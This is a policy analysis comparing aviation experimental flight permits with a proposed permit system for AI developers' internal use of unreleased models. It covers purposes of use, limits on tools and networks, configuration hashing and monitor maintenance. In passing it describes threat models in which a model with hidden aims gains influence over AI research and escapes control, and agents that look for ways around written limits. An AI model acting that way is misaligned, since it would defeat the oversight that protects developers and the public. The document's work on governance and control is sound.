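# Experimental flight permits as a model for internal use of AI models before release

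## Uncertified aircraft, unreleased models and what is being compared

An experimental flight permit allows an aircraft to fly before its maker has shown that it meets the safety rules for ordinary service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this permission as an experimental certificate, and the European Union's equivalent is the permit to fly. Both restrict flights to a stated purpose and set written limits. At companies that develop artificial intelligence, employees and, increasingly, software may also use an unfinished model for months before the company offers it to customers. A similar permit is one possible way to govern that use. How well the idea applies depends on what a flight permit is for and whether an unreleased model is in a similar position to an uncertified aircraft.

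### Why aircraft fly before certification

Aircraft ordinarily need two approvals. A type certificate is the authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules, and an airworthiness certificate allows an individual aircraft to fly. eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the online text of the US rules, says that the manufacturer of a new aircraft normally presents a statement that the aircraft conforms to the certified design. The FAA then inspects the aircraft, without reassessing the design, and issues a standard airworthiness certificate if the aircraft conforms and is in condition for safe operation.

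The rules that an aircraft design must meet can be very specific. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI models on the pattern of aircraft certification, gives two examples from the US code. From 400 feet above the take-off surface, a twin-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. Each emergency light must have enough power for ten minutes of the required illumination after an emergency landing. Engineers can test the light in a laboratory. They can calculate the climb gradient beforehand, but the calculation depends on assumptions about drag, thrust and handling that they can confirm only in flight, so an applicant has to fly the aircraft to finish showing that it complies with a rule of this kind.

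If the standard airworthiness certificate were the only one, a design could not get its type certificate without flight tests, and the test aircraft could not be certified to fly until the design had its type certificate. The experimental certificate solves this problem. It is a special airworthiness certificate for aircraft flown for a listed experimental purpose, and the US list includes showing compliance with the regulations. A certificate for that purpose lasts at most three years before renewal, whereas a standard certificate generally stays in force as long as the owner keeps the aircraft registered and properly maintained.

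The European permit to fly serves a similar purpose on a slightly different basis. *Permit to fly*, a guidance page from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes it as a derogation for an aircraft that needs to fly but cannot hold a normal certificate because it does not comply with the applicable rules. The permit depends on approved flight conditions, meaning the configuration, limits and supporting evidence under which the aircraft can fly safely. A manufacturer may need a permit even when the design is not new, for example to ferry a half-completed aircraft between two factories or to deliver a new aircraft of an approved design before its registration is complete.

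An applicant for a permit generally names a purpose, proposes limits, and supplies substantiation, meaning analysis, calculation or testing that shows the aircraft can fly safely within those limits. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), US applicants must tell the FAA how long the experiment will take or how many flights it needs, and over which areas, along with any other information the FAA finds necessary to safeguard the general public. The authority, or in Europe sometimes an organisation with delegated powers, approves the conditions and issues the permit. The aircraft then flies for that purpose and within those limits, away from densely populated areas. An operator who wants the certificate changed must apply again. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate, after which the owner must surrender it on request.

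### What happens to a model before release

Training a frontier model, one close to the most capable of its day, can take several months. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. The developer then fine-tunes it for a narrower role, such as a helpful assistant. Developers commonly copy a model partway through training to analyse its progress, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes. Such a copy, called a checkpoint, is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pythia, a public family of 16 research models, includes 154 checkpoints for each model. A checkpoint is a working model that anyone with its weights and enough computing power can run.

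The release gate, at the other end of the process, is the decision, with its required tests, that a model must pass before the company offers it to outside users. A model that has not passed is an ungated model, even if it has passed an earlier check for staff use. Internal use is any use of a model inside the company that develops it. Stix and colleagues call this internal deployment and define it as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation. The users can be agents as well as people. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer), a browser or a code repository, and one agent may well call on another.

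Companies have practical reasons to begin early. Employees who use a model in their daily work, a practice the software industry calls dogfooding, find faults that a fixed set of tests would miss. Researchers need access to unfinished models for experiments, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request and that companies keep from the public for that reason. Companies also use models to write code. AI systems were generating more than a quarter of Google's new code by 2024, and at an AI developer some of that work goes into the next model, such as writing training software or selecting and cleaning data.

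Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, made the general case for concern about the internal use of unreleased models. They argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that make them, and that commercial pressure will keep them there longer. A company that can automate the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive staff, may gain more from using a model in its own research than from selling access to it. Release would also let competitors study the model. Some systems might therefore never be released.

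The second half of the argument is that internal models may have weaker safeguards. Developers usually put a public model through safety training and testing, partly because public failures drive away customers and damage the developer's reputation. Those incentives are weaker for a model that only employees use. The internal model may also have more resources, including large amounts of computing power, the company's code and perhaps write access to the systems that train or monitor its successors. The primer concentrates on two possible outcomes. In one, a model covertly pursuing its own aims gains influence over AI research and escapes human control. In the other, a small group inside a company accumulates power that nobody outside can see.

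The evidence for this argument is stronger on timing, where a few cases are documented, than on safeguards and permissions. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. On safeguards and permissions, Stix and colleagues reason from incentives, and they acknowledge that no public evidence shows what internal systems can access. Their statement that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" is therefore a judgement about what outsiders could see in 2025. A company might have had strict private rules. But the case for looking at permits requires only that use inside the company can begin months before release, and that a check at release comes too late to limit it.

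Could a written, limited and revocable "internal-use permit" govern a developer's internal use of a model, from the first usable checkpoint until the model passes the release gate? Such a permit is hypothetical. It would specify who or what may use a particular checkpoint, for which work, with which tools and for how long, and the evidence that supports the permission. It would not authorise training or release.

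### The nearest published proposals

The closest precedent is an appendix to the Apollo primer, in which Stix and colleagues discuss the FAA's experimental certificate and the licensing of test nuclear reactors. They draw three lessons: governments do oversee products before commercial release, they usually do so by issuing permits once an applicant has shown that the planned activity is safe, and the permit restricts what the applicant may then do. They left both industries out of their main text because, they argue, a failed test flight usually does local damage, while AI has more in common with pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, whose harms can spread widely and quickly and are hard to undo.

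This is a serious objection to relying on aircraft alone. Keeping a test flight away from towns protects the people in them because the aircraft can only come down near where it is flying. A model with a network connection has no comparable geographic limit. But the objection concerns the size and spread of the harm, and the case for using permits largely still holds, since the industries that Stix and colleagues prefer use them too. A US manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test an unregistered pesticide. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must state the maximum number of people who may receive it. The primer takes that rule as a model for internal usage policies, company documents that would set out who may use an advanced system and under what conditions. These policies closely resemble the limits section of a flight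 permit, but Stix and colleagues address them to companies and do not make them part of a permit process with an applicant, substantiation and an expiry date.

Two years earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had cited the US operating rule for experimental aircraft and the registration rule for dangerous pathogens when discussing approval at the development stage. They also suggested that a developer should not deploy a model whose severe risks cannot be adequately reduced, and that any further experimentation with it could require a regulator's approval. Such approval would permit use without release, but only for a model that has already had a bad assessment. An internal-use permit would have to cover the ordinary case, in which the assessment is unfinished.

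*Certified Safe* is the most detailed attempt to apply aviation procedure to AI, and its proposal is modelled on the type certificate. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer plans to use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) in training. The developer must first obtain a Training Authorization. The application describes the model and the training schedule, predicts how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction, and sets out safety measures and data-centre security. During training, the developer tests the checkpoints against the predictions. If a result falls outside the range, the developer must revise its later predictions, and if the model is far more capable than predicted, the regulator's board may halt the training.

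Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator draw up a certification basis, the list of requirements that the finished model must meet. After training, the developer carries out the agreed experiments, and if the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use. The scheme treats internal use as a form of deployment. A model meant only for trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias than a public one, but a company that secretly used a model before approval would be breaking the rules. The scheme has no status between training and deployment. If engineers want a promising checkpoint to review code next month and certification is still half a year away, the Training Authorization lets them train and test the checkpoint, but they can't use it for work without a deployment card. In aviation, the experimental certificate fills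 that gap.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the aviation comparison to a much larger audience with his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that AI regulation should be modelled on agencies like the FAA, and that frontier models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing". He also argued that governments should be able to block or reverse a release that threatens public safety. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI models regulated like airplanes* reports that a qualified third party would test each advanced model for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. The power to block deployment would be limited to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

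The proposal applies its control at release, which is poorly suited to two of the four risks. Automated research and development happens inside the developer, with models that may never be offered to customers, and a loss of control could begin there too. A government that can block a release can't address either risk unless its powers also cover internal use. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November 2026 with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to its opening, whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

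### A public standard and a company's own gate

The two cases differ first in what follows the permit. A manufacturer that flies under an experimental certificate to show compliance is working towards published requirements that every competitor must also meet. The FAA adds special conditions for novel design features, as it did 32 times for the Airbus A380, and these are also public. The test pilots know what they have to demonstrate, and outsiders can later check whether they did.

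A release gate has no comparable standard behind it. The developer largely chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and decides whether the model has reached them. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that are demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but it does not list them. Anderljung and colleagues described the evaluation methods of 2023 as at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI and found that most of what the framework needed to work did not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments.

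In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release but, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, did not make testing mandatory. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that two bills then under discussion would license private verification organisations but would not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a given model. As an example of what can happen without a standard, he recounts that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company had told officials of a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats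 eye oversight*, described US AI legislation as largely stalled, though he thought that might change once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

An internal-use permit would therefore be followed by a test that the permit holder can rewrite. Evidence gathered under the permit might still be good, but no outside authority would have set in advance how much of it is enough. The holder also has less incentive to move on to release. An aircraft manufacturer makes its money from aircraft that customers can put into ordinary service, which requires a type certificate. An AI developer benefits from a model as soon as its own staff can use it, and if Stix and colleagues are right about the incentives, it may sometimes prefer not to release the model.

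Some US experimental certificates cover aircraft that are not on their way to certification. Certificates for exhibition, air racing and amateur-built aircraft normally have no expiry date, and the owners may never seek a type certificate. A model that a company means to keep for itself is more like one of these aircraft than a prototype airliner. Because no later, stricter check would follow, the limits and evidence in the model's permit would have to provide enough assurance by themselves.

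## Setting the purpose of use

An application for a flight permit starts with the purpose because the rest of the application depends on it. A flight to measure how an aircraft stalls needs a different crew, area and evidence from a flight to show the same aircraft to a buyer. An internal-use permit would also start with the purpose, but the purpose would be harder to write. An aircraft makes one flight at a time, whereas a company can run many copies of a checkpoint at once, with some taking a safety test while others fix the software that will train the next model.

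### The purposes in the aviation rules

eCFR's *Subpart H—Airworthiness Certificates* lists the purposes for which the FAA issues experimental certificates, and four of them have some bearing on an unfinished AI model. Research and development covers the testing of new design concepts, equipment, installations and operating techniques, and of new uses for aircraft. Showing compliance covers flights towards a type certificate, as well as flights that substantiate a major design change or show that the aircraft meets the function and reliability requirements. Crew training is for the applicant's own flight crews. Market surveys, a heading that includes sales demonstrations and the training of customers' crews, come with extra conditions.

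The European list in EASA's *GM to Subpart P* has sixteen entries and, like the United States list, includes development, compliance, crew training and market survey. Its crew training entry is narrower, covering people who will carry out test flights before the design is approved. Several other entries describe a single journey, such as flying an aircraft to where mechanics will work on it. EASA notes that the authority may issue a permit for a listed purpose but need not.

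Manufacturers cannot add to these lists themselves. The United States changed its list in 2025 through a published rule that, according to the Department of Transportation, amends the duration, eligible purposes and operating limitations of experimental aircraft. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* lists one new purpose as repositioning a former military aircraft so that it can operate as a public aircraft. If an AI company kept its own list, it could add an entry whenever an engineer thought of a new use, so the list would limit very little.

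Under section 21.193(d), a US applicant must declare the areas for the flights and their estimated time or number, and an inspector can check the stated purpose against these details. For example, if the stated purpose is to explore an aircraft's handling, forty flights over a desert are plausible, but four hundred flights between two cities look like a transport service.

In a comparable entry for a model, a company might state that an agent will attempt 2,000 coding tasks in two named repositories over six weeks, to find out how often its changes pass review without correction. An approver could ask why the company needs 2,000 tasks and not 200. The aviation rule requires only an estimate, so the figure is not automatically a limit. An internal-use permit would probably have to make it a limit because, unlike extra test flights, another 10,000 tasks would cost the company little and would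 not need a pilot.

### Fifty hours before a sales demonstration

Section 21.195 sets stricter requirements for market surveys, sales demonstrations and customer crew training. The applicant must have an inspection and maintenance programme and show that the aircraft has flown for at least 50 hours. Five hours are enough if the aircraft is an altered version of a type that already has its certificate. The FAA may reduce either figure if the applicant adequately justifies it.

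The rule contains no reason for the fifty-hour figure, but its effect is that the manufacturer's own crews fly the aircraft first, for research or compliance, and prospective buyers and customers' pilots come aboard later. Fifty hours without trouble cannot show that serious failures are rare, but they give the manufacturer's staff a chance to find the obvious faults before outsiders fly in the aircraft.

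An AI developer could adopt the same order by requiring a period of use by its own staff before any partner company tries the model. Hours would not be a suitable measure, however, because one hundred copies running in parallel would reach fifty hours in half an hour, and they could all spend it on similar tasks. A count of varied tasks that people have reviewed, spread over a minimum number of weeks, would be closer to what the aviation rule achieves. The five-hour allowance for altered aircraft is also a doubtful precedent for a new version of a released model. Engineers can usually say which parts of an aircraft an alteration affects, but further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to alter.

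### Other purposes and paid carriage

Two bans in section 91.319 make the purpose binding. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *Part 91—General Operating and Flight Rules* prohibits operating an experimental aircraft for any purpose other than the one for which the FAA issued the certificate. It also prohibits using the aircraft to carry people or property for compensation or hire in listed operations, which include agricultural flying and every operation that requires an air carrier or commercial operator certificate. The older wording prohibited all carriage for compensation or hire.

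The main exception is for flight training. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) treats flight training as carrying a person for hire, so without an exception a paid lesson in an experimental aircraft could break the ban. Since December 2024, an operator who provides both the aircraft and the instructor can apply for a letter of deviation authority. The application must reach the FAA at least 60 days before the planned flights and include a detailed training programme. The letter normally excludes demonstration and "discovery" flights. An owner who hires a separate instructor needs no letter, as long as nobody advertises the aircraft for training or profits from its use. The 2025 rule added an exception that lets certain experimental aircraft carry people or property for hire on flights that support space operations.

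The hire ban still lets a company use an experimental aircraft in its own business. *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations*, a Midwest Flyer article, explains that a flight carrying only the operator's own employees is not for hire if they are necessary for the purpose of the flight. An employee may also fly the company's property in the company's aircraft, because the flight is then incidental to the company's business. A company violates the ban when it takes payment for carrying somebody else's people or goods.

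The hire ban also does not cover everything of value that a flight produces. David Josephson asked the FAA about his plan to survey magnetic fields from an amateur-built aircraft with his own sensors. He thought other people might later want to buy the data. The agency's lawyers replied that the hire ban did not prevent the sale, since he would not be carrying anyone or anything for payment, but that other limits on his certificate might rule out the flights themselves (FAA, 2013).

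A developer that uses an ungated model on its own code is much like the company that flies its own property. It provides no service to an outsider, so a rule copied from the hire ban would not restrict most internal use. The rule might not even apply when the developer sells a product containing code the model wrote, which resembles the sale of Josephson's data. The ban on flying for a purpose the certificate doesn't cover is more useful to copy. Under that ban, a manufacturer whose certificate covers only compliance flights may not use the aircraft to carry even its own spare parts between its factories.

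### Classes of internal use

Stix and colleagues distinguish access to an internal system from the work a company uses it for. A permit's purpose concerns the work. The classes below are a hypothetical way to divide that work.

| Class of use | What the model does | Nearest flight purpose | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated evaluation | Answers fixed tests with no connection to company systems | Research and development; showing compliance | Test results |
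| Employee chat | Answers questions and drafts documents for staff | Crew training, in part | Advice that staff have acted on |
| Coding with repository access | Writes and edits the company's software | None | Code in daily use |
| Long autonomous research | Plans and runs experiments for hours or days | None | Findings that guide later decisions |
| Building or training the next model | Selects data, writes training code, grades answers | None | A successor model |
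| Early access for partners | Works for selected outside companies | Market surveys; customer crew training | Work in other companies' hands |

Three of the classes have no real counterpart in the aviation lists, and they cover the company's most valuable uses of the model. The phrase "research and development" makes this easy to miss. In the US rule, it means research that tests the aircraft or something fitted to it. An agent that spends three days running experiments on a new training method is doing research on something other than itself. If a permit borrowed the aviation phrase without defining it, a company could fairly claim that it covered both kinds of research.

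The last column of the table shows another difference. An aircraft's flight ends when it lands, and the aircraft stays on the ground once its certificate expires. But code that an agent wrote under a permit keeps running after the permit expires, and the agent's work may affect a successor model for years. The stated purpose would therefore have to cover what the company may do with the output as well as what the model may do.

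Ordinary coding can also be hard to tell apart from work on the next model, since an agent uses the same tools to fix a bug in the company's payroll system and in its training software. A permit could separate the two by where the output goes. Any output used to train, grade or monitor another model would belong to the stricter class, however routine the task looked. Monitoring belongs there because a monitor that misses bad behaviour weakens the check on every model it watches. Stix and colleagues similarly treat models that monitor other models as one of the few exceptions to their view that small, specialised systems rarely pose severe risks inside a company.

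Early access for partners is external use, because people outside the developer use the model. It belongs on the list because a company might otherwise describe it as an extension of its own testing. Aviation rules address the same problem by listing market surveys as a separate purpose, subject to the 50-hour condition. A developer could also make partner access a separate purpose with its own condition, or treat it as a release and put the model through the full release gate.

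### One permit or several

Separate permits would require a company to justify each class of use with evidence specific to it. Six weeks of helpful answers in employee chat are weak evidence of how an agent will behave with write access to a repository, but under a single permit the company might rely on the chat record to justify both uses. Separate permits are also easier to withdraw. If an agent damages a repository, the company can stop the coding work and continue the isolated evaluations, which it may need to find the cause. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, a draft order for the agency's inspectors, mostly follows this pattern, with separate chapters for crew training, exhibition, racing and market surveys.

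One argument against requiring a separate permit for each class of work is the number of permits. A developer with ten checkpoints in use and six classes of work could need sixty, and whoever approved them would soon be signing without reading. The stronger argument is that someone has to review all of a checkpoint's permitted uses together. A permit to write code and a permit to review code may each look harmless, but together they let the model approve its own changes.

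Aviation rules allow purposes to be combined. An applicant for a European permit states the "purpose(s)" of the flights, and the FAA's draft order has a section on multiple-purpose experimental certificates. Under US operating rules, one aircraft can also be subject to different limits on different flights. For example, some aircraft hold a provisional certificate, an intermediate status before full certification. When the operator flies such an aircraft directly for type certification, the limits for experimental aircraft apply to that flight.

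A sensible arrangement would probably be one permit for each checkpoint, with a separate entry, estimate and approval for every class of use. The company would then have to label each session with its purpose. This is simple for a batch of tests but awkward when the purpose changes partway through a session, such as when an employee asks about a bug and then tells the agent to fix it. The company could make the employee open a new session, or apply the stricter limits from the start. Work on the next model might still deserve its own document, since the results outlast the checkpoint that the permit describes.

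### Productive work before release

AI practice differs most from aviation in the purpose of use. A manufacturer may earn money indirectly from an experimental aircraft, for example through sales demonstrations, but it does not normally put the aircraft into daily service while still testing whether the design is safe. AI developers can use a model in their daily work as soon as it is useful.

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on how much of a developer's work AI now does. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August,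 up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

Neither figure separates unreleased models from released ones. Some of the work, perhaps most of it, may have come from versions that customers could already use, and an internal-use permit would not have affected that work. The figures therefore overstate how much a company would lose under a strict purpose limit. Engineers who could not use the newest checkpoint for ordinary work would use the last released model instead, so the company would lose only the difference between the two. That difference could still be large when models are improving quickly, and it matters most in research, where a company hopes each model will speed up the next.

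The main argument for a strict limit is that a company can come to depend on the model. Stopping a trial delays only the trial, but if half the engineers have organised their week around an agent, stopping it delays products. The managers who must decide whether a worrying result is serious are then the same people who rely on the agent. People who depend on an agent may also check its work less carefully. A tester looks for faults, whereas an engineer with a deadline wants a finished change and may accept one that merely looks right. Productive use is also how the loss of control that Stix and colleagues fear would come about, and they add that a company might even use a model with hidden aims in place of its safety researchers.

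Supporters of early use can reply that ordinary work is the most realistic test. People who design a fixed test have to imagine faults in advance, while real work brings vague requests, undocumented systems and colleagues who change their minds. A model that can tell a test from real work might also behave better in the test. Real work also provides more tasks, because few companies would pay skilled staff to invent thousands of realistic ones and then throw the results away.

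The reply is right about realism, but it holds only if somebody measures the results. When a reviewer accepts an agent's change and nobody looks at it again, the company learns only that the change passed review. Productive use becomes a test if the company records the failures, including those that appear weeks later, and decides beforehand which results would make it stop. Under those conditions, the company would keep many of the benefits of early use and lose mainly speed.

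AI developers could copy a compromise in US aviation rules. When an aircraft has a provisional certificate, crews may train on it by simulating airline operations and the operator may carry out service tests, but nobody may use it for air transportation without special authorisation. The flying can resemble ordinary service, but no passengers depend on it. Similarly, an AI developer could have an agent attempt the same tasks as its engineers on a copy of the repository, then compare the two sets of changes and discard the agent's. The company would be paying for the work twice, so it would probably do this for only a few hundred tasks.

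After that, a complete ban on productive coding seems hard to justify, at least for software that engineers can inspect and restore. A bad change to an internal tool is a nuisance, but someone can usually reverse it. Mistakes in work on the next model are harder to undo. If an agent writes a faulty filter for the training data, the developer can correct the filter but cannot easily remove its effects from a model that has already learned from the data. There is a good case for keeping a model's contributions out of the main training run until that model has passed the release gate, or at least a similarly strict check.

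### When "testing" covers everything

A purpose limit can be so broad that it excludes nothing. Suppose a permit allows "testing the model in internal workflows". If an engineer has the agent move a customer database to a new system, the company learns something about how the agent handles long tasks. If a researcher has it choose training data for the next model, the company learns something about the agent's judgement. Every use of a new model produces some observation, so every use counts as a test. The US research and development purpose would have the same weakness in an AI permit, because it includes testing new uses, and almost any task is a new use for a new model.

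A similar problem has come up in aviation. Josephson's certificate was for "operating amateur-built aircraft", and the FAA's lawyers found that magnetic surveys did not appear to violate such a broad purpose. But the operating limitations that FAA policy required for amateur-built aircraft were narrower. After the initial flight tests, the owner could fly only for recreation and education, as stated in a program letter, in which the applicant describes the planned flying. If Josephson's certificate contained that limitation, he could make the survey flights only if they were solely for recreation and education.

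Program letters can be specific. An FAA memo about experimental military jets quotes a limitation that allows passengers on proficiency flights and on flights to and from the events outlined in the letter. The memo adds that the operating limitations are part of the certificate, so operators must follow them. An internal-use permit could have a similar attachment that lists the projects, the question each trial should answer, and the number of tasks each trial needs.

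To check whether a task is an experiment, the company could ask whether it would give the model the same task if nobody recorded how it went. If it would, the task is production, and the permit should say so and set conditions for it, much as the aviation rules do for sales demonstrations. The estimate in the application also helps, because once the coding agent has finished its 2,000 tasks, the company knows how often the agent's changes pass review and can no longer describe the next 2,000 as part of the same experiment.

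## Writing the limits on users, systems and configuration

After stating the purpose, an applicant for a flight permit writes the limits, which in Europe make up most of the flight conditions. Rule 21.A.708, which EASA publishes with its guidance, requires the conditions to cover the aircraft's configuration, the airspace, the crew, anyone else aboard, the operating limitations, any flight test programme, the maintenance arrangements and a method of controlling the configuration. The UK CAA's *21.A.708 Flight conditions* contains the same list.

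An internal-use permit could follow the list item by item, with network access in place of airspace and human supervisors in place of a crew. It is less clear whether written limits can restrain an agent that can look for ways around them, and several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on this.

### How specific a flight limit can be

EASA's guidance includes sample limitations for an aircraft that takes off above its certified maximum weight to carry extra fuel for a long flight. The total weight must not exceed 8,150 pounds. The auxiliary tanks may hold at most 106 gallons at the front, 164 in the centre and 45 at the rear, and the centre of gravity must stay between two stated points. The maximum speed is 205 miles per hour. While the aircraft is overweight, the pilot may not perform aerobatics or use the autopilot, and should avoid moderate to severe turbulence. After an overweight landing,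 or a flight through such turbulence, someone must inspect the aircraft for damage and log the findings, and the pilot must decide whether it is airworthy before taking off again.

Most of these limits address the flight's weight, which is the only unusual thing about it, and a pilot can check them with a gauge or a calculation. The turbulence rule is also realistic, because it covers pilots who hit turbulence despite trying to avoid it. The guidance says the excess weight should consist only of fuel, the equipment to carry it and navigation equipment, so an operator can't use the permit to move freight.

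Software could check compliance with a permit that let an agent propose changes in two named repositories, for at most four hours at a time and with no more than 20 copies running. If an AI company instead wrote that staff will use a model "responsibly and with appropriate oversight", nobody could tell afterwards whether an employee had broken that limit.

Aviation has vague limits too. The overweight sample requires the pilot to avoid areas with heavy air traffic but gives no number. The FAA once told a correspondent that it could not provide discrete definitions of the terms its rules use for populated and congested places. Pilots can look out of the window and use their judgement, but it would be unwise to let an agent judge which systems are sensitive, so an internal-use permit would have to name the machines and accounts.

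The table below suggests a counterpart for each item on the European list, other than the evidence.

| Flight condition | Possible counterpart for an AI model | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact checkpoint with its instructions, tools, surrounding software and safeguards | Software compares every file with the permit before a run starts |
| Itinerary and airspace | The networks, repositories and accounts that the model can reach | An engineer tries to reach forbidden systems from inside; a gateway logs every connection |
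| Flight crew | Named employees with training for this class of use | The login system consults the training records |
| Other persons aboard | Staff whose work or data the model handles | The company keeps a record of who has received a warning and agreed |
| Operating limitations | Permitted tools, run length and number of copies | The system that starts runs refuses to exceed the limits |
| Flight test programme | The planned tasks, their order and the results that stop the trial | A reviewer compares the completed tasks with the plan |
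| Maintenance | Regular checks of monitors, filters and passwords | Staff give the monitor a known bad case and see whether it raises an alarm |
| Configuration control | The changes that engineers may make without new approval | An auditor compares the change log with the files in use |

### The exact configuration

EASA's approval form requires the aircraft's serial number and the documents that define its configuration. For a checkpoint, the serial number could be a cryptographic hash, a short string, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Before each run, software could recalculate the hash of the weights and block the run if it differed from the one on the permit.

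An agent's behavior depends on its weights, its standing instructions, its tools, the program that passes its commands to a computer, and the filters that block some of its requests. FAA inspectors similarly certify an experimental uncrewed aircraft as a system, together with whatever it needs to operate safely, such as the control station and the data link. They do this under *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), an FAA order that is still active. They also record which software version the control station is running, although this may not be possible with some configurations. An AI developer should find it easier to record software versions because it wrote much of the software itself.

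Safeguards are the most important item for the permit to list. Developers switch off a model's cyber safeguards for cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic calls standard practice. A permit that named only the weights would cover the model whether its safeguards were on or off.

The description also has to remain accurate after the permit starts. EASA expects the applicant to have a method for handling changes and repairs that do not invalidate the conditions. Any other change needs approval, and sometimes a new permit. In the United States, eCFR's *Part 91* also bars an aircraft from carrying passengers after a repair or alteration that may have appreciably changed how it flies, until a qualified pilot has made a check flight and logged it. The check flight is not required if ground tests or an inspection show conclusively that the flight characteristics have not appreciably changed.

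A developer could sort its changes in a similar way. Engineers might correct a spelling mistake in a tool's description without approval. If they rewrote the model's standing instructions, they would repeat a fixed set of tests. Further training, a new tool or the removal of a safeguard would need new approval. Rewritten instructions are the difficult case, because no existing test can show conclusively that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

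An agent can also change without an engineer modifying it. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and within a session, the text a model has already produced affects what it does later. A permit could require every run to begin from an approved set of notes. The effect of earlier text is harder to control, which is one reason to limit the length of a run.

### Test areas and reachable systems

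Section 91.305 of the US flight rules, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Flight Test Areas*, allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. Section 91.319 covers every flight of an experimental aircraft. The aircraft must stay inside an area assigned by the FAA until someone has shown that it is controllable throughout its normal speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics. Without special authorisation, it may not fly over a densely populated area, in a congested airway, at night, or in conditions where the pilot cannot navigate by sight. The pilot must tell everyone aboard, and air traffic control when using its services, that the aircraft is experimental.

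The ban on flying over populated areas has exceptions. According to the Experimental Aircraft Association's page *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?*, the usual operating limitations let the pilot of a homebuilt aircraft cross such an area during take-off and landing, when air traffic control directs, or at a height from which the aircraft could land after an engine failure without endangering people on the ground.

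The June 2026 text of section 91.319 describes special limitations for take-offs and landings over densely populated areas. The 2025 rule went further, and since 24 July 2026 the FAA has been able to authorise certain experimental aircraft to fly over densely populated areas, in congested airways, or both, during all phases of flight. The FAA can therefore decide case by case, and it records each decision in the aircraft's written limitations.

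For a model, the equivalent of open water is an isolated network with copies of the files it needs. The equivalent of populated areas is the company's live services, its training systems and the public internet. Because a password can open a system anywhere, the permit would have to list the model's credentials as well as its network connections. The daylight rule suggests that agents could run only while a supervisor is on duty. Just as the pilot notifies air traffic control, the company could label an agent's accounts so that staff who run other systems recognise its activity.

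The exception for height is also useful, since height gives a pilot time to recover from a failure. Engineers might similarly let an agent change a valuable repository if they could restore the previous day's copy within an hour and nothing the agent wrote went live before then. This reasoning doesn't apply to secrets, because a company can't recall a customer's data after an agent has sent it elsewhere.

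Someone has to test a network limit by trying the connection, because a "no internet access" line in a settings file shows only what an engineer intended. Before a run, a person from outside the project could try to reach several forbidden addresses from inside the agent's environment. During the run, a gateway outside the agent's control could block every connection not on the allowed list and log the attempts.

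### Run length, test order and maintenance

Run length, number of copies and tools are the closest counterparts of an aircraft's weight and speed, because software can count them and enforce a maximum. A limit on run length means that a person has to look at the work before it continues. A limit on copies keeps the models from producing more work than people can review. For tools, the permit should distinguish read access from write access, since an agent that can read a database can do much less damage than one that can delete it.

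The flight test programme would become a list of tasks in a planned order, so that the agent attempts simple, reversible work first.

The safeguards around a model need maintenance, even though its weights do not wear out. A filter can stop working after a software update, and a password may stay valid long after the trial that needed it. Staff could test the monitors every week by giving them a record of known bad behaviour and checking whether the alarm reaches a person. They could also copy the turbulence rule by having an engineer read the full record of any run in which an agent tried to open a blocked connection, before anyone starts another run.

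### The crew of an agent that works alone

Every flight has a pilot in command, who under US rules is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. When an employee chats with a model, the employee fills this role by asking the question, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it. An agent that works through a list of tasks overnight has nobody in that role unless the permit assigns someone to it.

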